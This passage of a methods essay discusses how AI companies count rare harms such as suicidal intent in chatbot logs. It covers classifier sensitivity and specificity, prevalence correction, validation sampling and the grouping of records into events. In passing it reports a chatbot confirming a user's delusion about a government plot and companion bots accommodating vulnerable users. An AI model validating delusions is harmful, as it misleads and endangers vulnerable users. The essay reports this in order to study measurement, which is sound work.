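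Comparing groups can also hide errors in individual cases. Suppose 10 of the 100 conversations in a group are harmful, but the classifier flags 10 harmless ones instead. The group's flag rate is 10%, which matches the true rate of harmful conversations even though every flag is wrong.

A bigger problem arises if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose that 100 users hint at suicide. A classifier finds 60 of them, and a second model, which the company uses as the reference standard, finds 70. If both models miss the same indirect hints, all 60 may be among the 70. The company would then calculate a sensitivity of 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the classifier would find about 42 of the 70, giving the correct figure of 60%. An imperfect reference standard can therefore still be useful if it doesn't tend to miss the same cases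 as the classifier. Two models from one company, trained on similar data, seem likely to miss some of the same cases, although none of these studies measures how many. Chart review has the same weakness when the doctor never suspected that the drug had caused harm.

Using models from different companies should help, but it can show how unstable the labels are. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label the user's state and the chatbot's reply. The researchers then relabeled a fifth of the dialogues with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Changing the model altered the labels three to five times more than giving the same model four times as much of the conversation. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

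In the same study, agreement between one author and Gemini was 0.70 on 300 exchanges that people also labeled, slightly better than the 0.66 between the two authors. This suggests models can apply some definitions about as consistently as people do, which gives companies a reason to use them for labeling. Human labels were needed to show this.

### A label that more than doubles the count

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) shows what a human check can uncover. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. One of their classifiers, adapted from OpenAI's research, sorts conversations into asking for information, doing a task, and expressing (sharing emotions, statements or reflections). Expressing isn't a harm, but it resembles companies' distress categories because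 both require a judgment about what users are revealing about themselves.

One author labeled 194 of the conversations without seeing the classifier's labels. For expressing, the classifier's recall (sensitivity) was 0.78 and its precision (positive predictive value) was 0.35. If 100 conversations are truly expressive, the classifier finds 78 of them. Those 78 are only 35% of the conversations it labels expressive, so its total is 78 ÷ 0.35, or about 223, which is about 2.2 times the true number. In general, the ratio of the classifier's count to the true count is recall divided by precision.

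By the end of the period, the classifier labeled roughly a fifth of conversations in each country as expressing. If the same error rates applied then, the real share would be about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella call their raw figure a noisy upper bound. The correction is also noisy, because the sample must have contained fewer than 25 truly expressive conversations. With any more, the classifier would have made more than the roughly 37 errors implied by its accuracy of about 81%.

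The errors arise because users often reveal something personal to get a better answer. One described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. A person might label that message "asking", while a classifier labels it "expressing" because of its emotional content. A classifier for suicidal intent or emotional reliance could plausibly make the same kind of mistake when someone mentions a past depression while asking about a drug's side effects. It is unknown whether OpenAI's classifiers do this.

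The same researchers used another classifier to separate work, coursework and personal use. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.82, compared with 0.55 for the classifier that has "expressing" as a category. Accuracy depends on what is being labeled, as it does with billing codes.

### What other recent studies checked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, probably contains the most detailed validation of a harm count from an AI company. It looks for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that aren't really their own. A cheap model screens out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rates the rest from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. The researchers then use Clio to group conversations, which helps them describe what they found. Of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one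 week in December 2025, 0.076% were rated as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The 96% is the wrong figure for judging the 0.076%, because it counts a conversation as agreement when the model rates it "severe" and the person rates it "moderate", even though the person's rating would exclude it from the severe cases. The researchers also deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, because a random 50 would probably have contained none. The 74% therefore can't be read as the accuracy in ordinary traffic. The study doesn't give a sensitivity or positive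 predictive value for the severe level.

The 50 conversations were in English and came from users who had submitted feedback on Claude's answers. The test of the screening model also used feedback conversations. The screening model discarded 12% of those that the stronger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so this test also used one model to check another. The screening model kept about 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7% of the 1.5 million in the main study. The two groups evidently differ a lot, so the 12% figure may not apply to ordinary traffic.

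Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), all Stanford researchers, had less information to work with in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They designed 17 measures, including how much was at stake in a task and where users ran into trouble, and Anthropic used Clio to apply them to 249,834 conversations. For each measure, the researchers labeled 10 conversations from a public dataset and compared a model's labels with their own. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched 100% of the time on the same 10 conversations. This is a reasonable way to write instructions, but it doesn't test how accurate the model is on other conversations. Even ten out of ten on new conversations would be weak evidence, since a classifier that is right 74% of the time would get that score about once in 20 tries. The researchers then confirmed that most of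 the measures didn't give nearly every conversation the same label, but this doesn't show that the labels were accurate. They received only data about groups of conversations, so they couldn't read the ones behind a surprising result.

Google has gone further in protecting privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how people use its image generator. The analysts could not look at individual images or conversations, and relied instead on Urania, a tool that mathematically limits how much its output can reveal about any one user. In earlier tests, evaluators had preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without this protection, and an attempt to work out whose data was included had revealed little. These tests are useful checks of readability and privacy, but a summary can pass both and still be wrong about how many people did something.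 *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), also from Google, describes a system in which the company sees only anonymized totals. Staff using such a system can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right, so they would have to test the classifier on other conversations.

Other studies measure ordinary use or particular kinds of questions instead of harm. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) sorts conversations with its Copilot assistant by work activity, such as preparing instructional materials or advising on legal matters. Even perfect labels of this kind would not show whether the legal advice hurt anyone. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares a classifier of health questions with human labels on 100 conversations, 25 from each of four countries. But from each conversation it uses a message whose label matched the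 label of the whole conversation, which probably left out some of the harder cases.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which classifies how people spend their time with chatbots, has one of the better designs for checking a classifier. Two researchers used one set of conversations to develop the classifier and a separate set to test it, and they labeled the test set independently without seeing the model's answers. The classifier's agreement with the human consensus was 0.743, and it did about as well on the new conversations as on the ones used to develop it. A company could use the same procedure to check a classifier for suicidal intent, although it would need many more conversations to find enough cases.

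### What a sound check would look like

The studies of billing codes suggest how a company could check its published figure. It would first settle on one definition and one version of the classifier, then draw conversations from the same week, product and languages as the figure. It would have to include conversations that the classifier did not flag. Since almost all of these are harmless, it would help to use a second, much looser rule to pick out the most likely missed cases, as Oger and colleagues did with their computer search of hospital stays. Some of the remaining conversations also need checking, because the looser rule may miss cases too.

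Here is an example with invented numbers, for a million conversations:

| Group | Conversations | Read by clinicians | Judged to show suicidal intent | Estimated cases in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,500 | 500 | 300 | 900 |
| Flagged only by the looser rule | 20,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 300 |
| Flagged by neither | 978,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's positive predictive value is 60%, because 300 of the 500 flagged conversations were real cases. Its estimated sensitivity is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. The raw count of 1,500 is 25% higher than the estimated 1,200 cases. The sensitivity estimate is uncertain, though, because finding no cases in the last row's 2,000 conversations is still compatible with a rate of about 0.15%. That rate would mean almost 1,500 more missed cases and a sensitivity of 34%. An honest report would give the range from 34% to 75%, and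 the company could narrow it by reading more conversations.

Two clinicians who know the user's language would read each conversation in full, without knowing which group it came from or how the other had judged it, and a third would settle disagreements. They would label the same thing as the classifier, whether the user shows signs of suicidal intent, and leave the quality of the chatbot's reply for another study. At least some of the clinicians should work outside the company. The company would publish the definition, the counts in each group, the agreement between clinicians, and separate results for each category and major language.

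This would take a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount. The example requires 7,000 readings, plus time to settle disagreements, and OpenAI's experts have already reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Full conversations take longer to read than single responses, so the difference in effort would be larger than the difference in counts.

### Does having the full text make checking easier?

Someone who works on these systems might object that the comparison with billing codes is unfair to AI companies. A researcher who doubts a code needs the patient's chart and often can't get it. An AI company already has the conversation, and it can have a model read everything the classifier didn't flag. No hospital could afford to have people check charts that thoroughly. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. Clinicians could then review the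 conversations where models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

This objection is right that logs allow better checks than claims do on what a user wrote, and companies could make those checks more often. But most published harm counts don't come with such checks, and having the text is no advantage if nobody may read it. Users have good reasons for not wanting their conversations read. A woman who worked on OpenAI's team for disturbing conversations told a reporter that she used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. Anthropic lets a small number of employees read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules or auditing its safety systems, so a validation study of a few thousand conversations might fit within its existing practice, but it would not fit within Google's more private design.

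The text of a conversation also can't show whether the user was in danger. The closest equivalent to the Vancouver study, where clinicians assessed patients in person, would be for a company to invite a sample of flagged and unflagged users to a confidential interview with a clinician. Many would refuse, and the people in most trouble might refuse most often.

Donated conversations avoid part of the privacy problem, because the users have agreed to let researchers read them. They also allow outsiders to publish unflattering results, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did about their own measure. Their donors did small paid jobs online and were willing to hand over years of conversations for money. Someone who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT might well choose not to donate.

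## Why do small classification errors distort counts of rare harms?

When a harm is rare, nearly everyone a classifier examines is a non-case. Even a tiny error rate among them can produce more false flags than there are real cases, so the count depends more on the classifier's errors than on how common the harm is. A standard formula corrects for this, but it requires a very precise estimate of the classifier's specificity, which few companies or researchers have.

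### How false flags outnumber real cases

The true prevalence (P), the sensitivity (Se) and the specificity (Sp) determine what share of people a classifier flags. The false positive rate is 1 − Sp.

Cases make up P of all users, and the classifier flags Se of them. Non-cases make up 1 − P, and it wrongly flags 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups gives the apparent prevalence, A, which is the share of all users flagged:

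A = Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the part of that sum that comes from real cases, divided by the whole:

PPV = (Se × P) ÷ A

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, and 1,000 of them write messages that show suicidal intent. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 cases and 999 of the 999,000 non-cases, or 1,799 people in all, of whom 44% are true cases. Here is the same calculation for other specificities:

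| Specificity | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Total flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 800 | 999 | 1,799 | 44% |
| 99.95% | 800 | 500 | 1,300 | 62% |
| 99.99% | 800 | 100 | 900 | 89% |

If specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95%, flags fall by about 28%, even though the users haven't changed. If the number of suicidal users halved and the classifier stayed the same, flags would fall by only 22%. Sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 80% to 90% would add 100 flags, an increase of less than 6%.

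*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that went to content that breaks its rules. An AI model labels a sample of the site's content every day. Because false positives dominate the error when violations are rare, the team writes the model's instructions mainly to avoid them, as long as the model still finds enough of the real violations.

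The same arithmetic explains why a rule can do badly in a healthier population. In the Vancouver emergency departments, where drugs had harmed one patient in seven, the clearest billing codes were right 45.5% of the time when they indicated drug harm. If drugs had harmed only one person in 1,000, codes with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about 0.5% of the time.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not reveal the problem. The classifier in the example is 99.88% accurate, but one that never flagged anybody would score 99.9%. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. A simple keyword filter they tested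 on about 1.7 million comments from news sites was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

### Correcting the count

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It is the formula for apparent prevalence, solved for P:

P = (A + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false flags, and dividing by the denominator scales up what remains to allow for missed cases. In the example, the numerator is 0.001799 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.000799, and the denominator is 0.8 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.799. Dividing gives a rate of 0.001, or 1,000 users, which is the true count.

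The formula works here because the example supplies the exact specificity. If the company believed the specificity was 99.95% when it was really 99.9%, the formula would give 1,625 cases. It would give 374 if the company believed the specificity was 99.85%, and −252 if it believed 99.8%. A negative count at least shows that something is wrong, though some researchers replace it with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

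A validation study of ordinary size can't determine which specificity is right. If the classifier flags 10 of 10,000 known non-cases, its estimated specificity is 99.9%. But the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, so the corrected count could be anything from zero to about 1,650. Reviewers would need to check roughly 380,000 non-cases to estimate the false positive rate to within 10% of its value.

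This happened in a well-known study of COVID-19. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 were positive. After adjusting for who had volunteered, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. Their evidence on the test's false positive rate included 401 samples known to be negative, 2 of which tested positive. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalyzed the results without the adjustment for volunteers, but accounted for uncertainty about the false positive rate. It estimated that between 0 and 1.8% had been infected, which means all 50 positives could have been false.

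A company that holds the logs can instead read a random sample of the flagged conversations, which takes less work. In the example, reading those of 400 flagged users would give the positive predictive value to within about five percentage points. Multiplying that value by the 1,799 flags gives roughly 710 to 890 real cases, without a separate estimate of specificity. Pinterest publishes its uncorrected figure internally and, as a rule of thumb, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured prevalence.

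Neither method helps if the classifier cannot detect the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI judges that check the work of other AI systems in live use. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct.

### How many unflagged records someone has to read

Reviewers who read only flagged records learn nothing about the 200 cases that the classifier missed. Those cases make up about one in 5,000 of the 998,201 unflagged users. Reviewers would have to read the records of about 15,000 randomly chosen unflagged users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

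Estimating how many there are takes far more work. Wei and colleagues calculate that measuring a prevalence of one in 1,000 to within 20% takes 95,941 randomly chosen labels. By the same formula, one in 5,000 takes about 480,000. (The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the whole. If the service had only these million users, about 320,000 would be enough.)

A rough estimate of the missed cases can still give a useful figure for sensitivity. If the company only needs to know that the 200 missed cases number between 100 and 300, it needs about 77,000 reviews. If it already knows that the classifier found 800 cases, sensitivity must then be between 73% and 89%.

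Stratified sampling reduces the review work further. A second classifier scores all the unflagged records, and software groups them by score. Reviewers read a small pilot sample from each group, then concentrate on the groups that are large or contain a substantial mix of cases and non-cases. The analyst then weights each group's result by the size of the group. A poor second classifier wastes reviewers' effort but doesn't bias the result, because people decide what counts as a case.

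Suppose the second classifier puts 150 of the 200 missed cases into a group of 20,000 users. Dividing the reviews optimally between that group and the other 978,000 users reduces the number needed from about 77,000 to about 29,000. Around four-fifths of those reviews still go to the larger group, and reviewers would expect to find only one case in them, so the result would be less reliable than the formula implies.

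In practice the savings may be smaller. Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in six Reddit forums and estimated that stratified sampling would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. In the legal advice forum, where attacks were rarest, stratified sampling would need 5,027 labels instead of 7,591. Pinterest uses a related method that oversamples content that looks risky or gets many views, then corrects for this in the analysis. At the same labeling cost, its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

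### When errors differ between groups

Comparing flag counts between two groups is safe only if the classifier has the same error rates in both. Suppose two languages each have a million users and 1,000 true cases, and the classifier's sensitivity is 80% in both. If specificity is 99.95% in the first language and 99.9% in the second, the classifier will flag 38% more users in the second. Different error rates can also hide a real difference. If the second language had 1,600 true cases but sensitivity were only 50%, the classifier would flag 1,798 users, almost the same number as with 1,000 cases and 80% sensitivity.

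Differences this large do occur between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs or profanity, and on harmless statements that resemble hate. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model, missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. If these statements were equally common in English and Arabic, the model would correctly flag about two and a half times as many in English. Hindi also had the lowest rate of false flags, so a company that checked only false flags might conclude that it was treating Hindi speakers best.

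The test cases were deliberately hard, and Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than to moderate hate speech, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary traffic. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds systems of this kind. But the gap between English and Arabic is too large for these factors to explain.

Small tests can suggest gaps in error rates that don't exist, and they can easily miss real ones. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten languages, 100 test cases in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, chance alone would put the best and worst languages about nine percentage points apart. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a moderation system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 in English. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test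 had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

False flags can also make heavy users seem more distressed than other users when they aren't. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 50,000, at random. Someone who sends 50 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, while someone who sends 500 has about a 1% chance. A classifier could also wrongly flag teenagers if they joke about death, but none of these studies reports errors by age.

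A classifier may also judge replies from one version of an AI model more accurately than replies from another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers.

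When the errors differ between groups, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues recommend correcting each group using its own sensitivity and specificity (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). But each group then needs its own validation sample. When Fiedler did this with the same judge, the interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points.

OpenAI faces this problem when it compares versions of ChatGPT. It estimated that an update reduced undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. OpenAI doesn't specify whether an automated grader produced that figure. If one did, the comparison depends on the grader being about equally accurate for both versions. The drop is so large that grading errors probably don't explain all of it, but they could make the estimate too high or too low.

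### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

All these corrections assume that someone can identify the true cases. When nobody can, analysts can use latent-class models, which treat each person's true status as hidden, or latent. The analyst takes two or more imperfect sources and looks for values of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that would explain how often the sources agree.

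Mbutiwi and colleagues used a latent-class model to reanalyze the Ontario study of opioid overdoses, which covered 88,500 deaths. The study had two sources, ICD codes in death records and a review of coroners' reports. Both identified 388 deaths as due to prescription opioids. The coroners' reports alone identified another 154, the codes alone identified 37, and neither identified the remaining 87,921. If the coroners' reports were always right, the codes found 388 of the 542 prescription opioid deaths, or 72%.

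The model has five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each source. But the four counts add up to a known total, so they provide only three independent facts, and the researchers had to make assumptions to estimate the rest. They assumed that the true prevalence was between 0 and 10.2%, with every value equally likely, a range loosely based on a Finnish autopsy study. For sensitivity and specificity they tried several ranges, the widest of which allowed anything from 0 to 100%. They also assumed conditional independence, which means that when one source is wrong about a death, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

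With the widest ranges, the model estimated the codes' sensitivity at 84%, with an interval from 71% to 99%. The increase from 72% comes mostly from a tiny change in the specificity of the coroners' reports, which the model estimated at 99.9%. One false positive per 1,000 among nearly 88,000 non-cases is about 88 deaths. If 88 of the 154 deaths that the codes seemed to miss were not opioid deaths, the codes identified 388 of 454 opioid deaths, or 85%.

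Conditional independence is the assumption most open to doubt. The researchers argue that it holds because the two sources came from separate databases and used different criteria. But coroners also certify deaths, so a coroner's mistake could appear in both sources. If both missed the same deaths, the model would overestimate the codes' sensitivity.

A second population with a different prevalence would provide as many independent facts as unknowns, but only if each source were equally accurate in both populations. The results by language make that assumption risky for AI logs. A company could fit a latent-class model to the labels of two classifiers without anyone reading a conversation, but both classifiers might well miss the same indirect hints. Pairing a classifier with a different kind of evidence, such as reports from users' families, would probably work better.

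### What OpenAI published

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote that compares its search for unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to trade some precision for recall, accepting some false positives to find a useful share of those conversations. Among 10,000 people, a test for such a disease with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity will usually flag the one who is sick and about ten who are healthy. The comparison fits because OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows possible psychosis or mania.

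The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the apparent prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity. OpenAI published estimated prevalences, such as 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, but did not explain whether these were raw shares of users flagged or had already been corrected. Its post also omits the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of conversations checked.

Suppose the 0.15% is the share of users flagged, with no correction for errors. That would be 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. If the system had 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, the true number would be about 1 million. With the same sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true number would be about 500,000. If the system never raised a false flag but missed half the cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. All three estimates would be consistent with what OpenAI published.

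## When do several records count as one event?

Even if every label in a database were correct, counting the labeled records would not give the number of harmful events. One heart attack can produce several insurance claims, and one person in crisis can send a chatbot hundreds of messages. Analysts have to decide which records describe the same event, a step called event grouping. A reasonable change to the grouping rule can alter a count by a fifth in claims data, and by far more in databases of AI incidents.

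### How claims become episodes

Health researchers call a set of claims that belong together an episode. The simplest rule sets a maximum gap between consecutive claims. If a claim falls within that gap, the analyst adds it to the current episode. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

Suppose the woman with gastritis has claims on days 0, 1, 3, 20, 45 and 80. The gaps between them are 1, 2, 17, 25 and 35 days.

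| A new episode needs a gap of more than | Days covered by each episode | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0–3, 20, 45, 80 | 4 |
| 30 days | 0–45, 80 | 2 |
| 60 days | 0–80 | 1 |

The 30-day rule is right to merge the claims on days 20 and 45 with the first three if they were for follow-up visits, but if her stomach healed and the aspirin inflamed it again, the rule counts a second injury as part of the first. We can't tell from the dates alone which happened. *The Barcelona Injury Surveillance System (BISS) for Safer Cities* describes a system that treats visits less than 31 days apart as one episode, and warns that this can split one injury into two episodes or merge two injuries into one.

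The count also depends on when the 30 days start. The rule in the table measures from the latest claim, so an episode can continue indefinitely. If the analyst instead measures from the *first* claim, the woman has three episodes, starting on days 0, 45 and 80. A Korean study of food poisoning, *Foodborne Illness-Related Diagnostic Coding and Healthcare-Utilization Patterns in South Korea, 2023*, counts from the day the patient's prescribed medicine runs out. Someone who receives ten days of tablets on day 0 and returns on day 35 is still in the same episode, because only 25 days have passed since the last tablet.

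Billing practices create some of the gaps and overlaps. Korean hospitals bill a stay of more than 30 days in 30-day pieces, so a patient who spends 70 days in the hospital after a heart attack generates three claims. In *Identification of acute myocardial infarction and stroke events*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2023) count a new episode only if the two claims start more than 28 days apart and at least three days separate the end of one from the start of the next. The claims from the 70-day stay meet the first condition but not the second, so they count as one episode.

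Follow-up visits are harder because doctors often carry an old diagnosis over to a new visit. Cho and colleagues therefore count a second heart attack only if the patient also had a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery, and either the episode lasted at least three days or the patient died. When they checked their rules against medical records from 24 hospitals, about 92% of the first heart attacks were real, compared with 78% of the repeat ones, even though the rule for repeats was much stricter.

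Hospital transfers are easier to group into one event than follow-up visits. *Constructing episodes of inpatient care* (Fransoo, Yogendran and colleagues, 2012) studied intensive care patients in Manitoba, Canada, where each hospital opens its own record when a patient arrives. Treating every record as a separate stay overstated the number of episodes by 7% to 10%. Allowing two days between records instead of one made little difference, and neither did also requiring a code showing a transfer. Transfers usually take less than a day, so any sensible cutoff catches nearly all of them, whereas follow-up visits can come at any time, and no cutoff separates them cleanly from new events.

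Sometimes an insurer's policy determines the rule. Medicare requires certain outpatient claims within 72 hours of each other to be on one bill, so *Defining emergency department episodes by severity and intensity* groups emergency visits within three days. The paper acknowledges that this may undercount patients who go home and return the next day with a new emergency.

### How much the choice changes a count

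In *Measurement of skeletal related events in SEER-Medicare*, Aly, Onukwugha and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of changing the maximum episode length. They searched the Medicare claims of 8,997 men whose prostate cancer had spread, looking for bone complications and their treatment, and grouped the claims into episodes of at most 14, 21 or 28 days.

| | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days | Change from 14 to 28 days |
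|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation to bone | 5,910 | 4,907 | 4,439 | −25% |
| Fracture | 7,342 | 6,505 | 5,990 | −18% |
| Pressure on the spinal cord | 974 | 880 | 823 | −16% |
| Bone surgery | 643 | 638 | 637 | −1% |
| **All episodes** | 14,869 | 12,930 | 11,889 | −20% |

The radiation count is probably the most sensitive to the window because patients often receive radiation in repeated sessions, while few of these men had bone surgery more than once. The number of men with at least one complication was 4,176 under every window, because grouping a man's records always leaves at least one event.

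The 21-day window comes from drug trials, where researchers use it to avoid counting a spinal problem and the surgery for it as two events. Aly and colleagues doubted that it suits claims, partly because patients outside trials are more likely to delay care. They compared the windows with one another and not with patients' charts, so the study can't show which one is most accurate.

Grouping can also change a comparison between patients. *Temporal windowing of recurrent sinusitis improves EHR-based immunodeficiency classification* (Chin, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used health records to study sinus infections in people with weakened immune systems, including a group with low antibody levels after taking the drug rituximab. When the researchers counted every visit that led to antibiotics as a separate infection, the rituximab group had significantly more infections than similar patients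 with normal immunity. When they grouped visits that were close together, the difference in total infections was no longer statistically significant, although the difference in infections per year still was. The grouped data also showed that the rituximab patients' infections lasted longer and took more visits to treat, so some of the extra infections in the first count were repeat visits for an infection that was slow to clear.

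### When a case counts as new

To count how many people *develop* a condition, analysts need another rule to exclude those who already had it. They usually require a period with no earlier claims for the condition. If that period is too short, they count some old cases as new.

Griffiths, O'Malley and colleagues (2013), in *Misclassification of incident conditions using claims data*, looked for conditions that first appeared in the three months after a breast cancer diagnosis. When they required 36 prior months without a claim for the condition, about 34 women per 1,000 seemed to develop diabetes. With only six months required, the figure was 76, and more than half of those women had diabetes claims from before that six-month period. The researchers recommend at least 24 months. Longer periods exclude more people, because the analyst must drop everyone whose insurance records don't go back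 far enough.

The right length depends on the condition. *The impact of lookback windows on the prevalence and incidence* cites a German study that needed at least four years for diabetes and an Australian one that needed only one year for stroke. For burns, *Methodological challenges in using the Finnish Hospital Discharge Register* recommends at least two years, which would catch 91% of the readmissions that occur within ten years.

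Even a long period shows only that a condition is new to the records. With the full 36 months, the rate of apparently new diabetes was about ten times as high in the women with breast cancer as in women without cancer. Cancer doesn't cause nearly that much diabetes. A woman newly diagnosed with cancer sees many doctors, who find and record conditions she may have had for years.

### What an AI company can count

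Analysts can count events in a usage log by at least five units: the message, the conversation, the account, the user-week and the coordinated campaign. Counting by user-week means counting each flagged user once per week, no matter how many of their messages the classifier flags. A coordinated campaign is a set of accounts that work together.

Suppose a chatbot user has six conversations with signs of suicidal thinking, one on each of the days in the gastritis example, and the classifier flags five messages in each. The log then contains 30 flagged messages, six flagged conversations and one flagged account. There are four flagged user-weeks if the company's week begins on day 0, and five if it begins on day 1. Grouping the conversations into episodes would again give four, two or one, depending on the gap.

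Conversation and account boundaries don't have much to do with how a person is feeling. A conversation ends when the user opens a new chat, so three weeks of paranoia like Allan Brooks's could be one conversation or dozens. One person may have several accounts, and a family may share one.

OpenAI published two figures on suicide-related signs, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. They cannot be combined to calculate the number of such messages per affected user, because their case definitions differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Suppose 100,000 users send 50 messages each in a week. Then 0.15% of the users is 150 people, and 0.05% of the messages is 2,500. Dividing gives about 17 messages per person, but some of the 2,500 messages would come from people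 outside the 150, and the published figures don't show how many.

OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance, 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, are easier to compare because OpenAI describes the signs in the same way for both.

A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, either. If the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and the user base didn't change, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If they were different people every week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The yearly figure must be somewhere in between, but OpenAI doesn't report how many flagged users had also been flagged in earlier weeks. To count new cases, OpenAI would need something like the claim-free period, such as six months of use without a flag. The evidence from claims suggests that the length of this period would greatly affect the count, though none of the company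 studies described so far tests this.

### Harm that no single message reveals

Some warning signs appear only when someone reads several records together. A user might write angrily about a former boss in one conversation and, a week later, ask in another how to find someone's home address. A classifier that processes one conversation at a time could reasonably label the second one harmless.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with this, in which a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, so old warning signs will drop out, much as old diabetes claims dropped out of the six-month search.

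In OpenAI's tests, the changes improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. On a five-point scale, the summaries scored 4.93 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests and measured ChatGPT's replies. The results suggest that earlier context matters in such cases, but they don't show how common these cases are or how many of them a count of single messages would miss.

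Linking records also reduces privacy and can spread errors. A false label on one conversation would normally affect only that conversation, but if records are linked, a mistaken note about one could make several later ones look dangerous.

Someone who reads every conversation in each account can still miss that the accounts are coordinated. Anthropic used Clio to find a search-engine keyword campaign that would have counted as one campaign but zero rule-breaking conversations.

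### How the AI Incident Database groups reports

Outside the companies, the records are mostly news stories, and one event can produce many of them. In the AI Incident Database, human editors group them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is a specific harmful or nearly harmful event, or a traceable series of such events. One incident can have many reports. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice goes under the same incident, as would a lawsuit filed years later. The guide sets no maximum gap between reports, because editors compare what happened instead of relying on dates.

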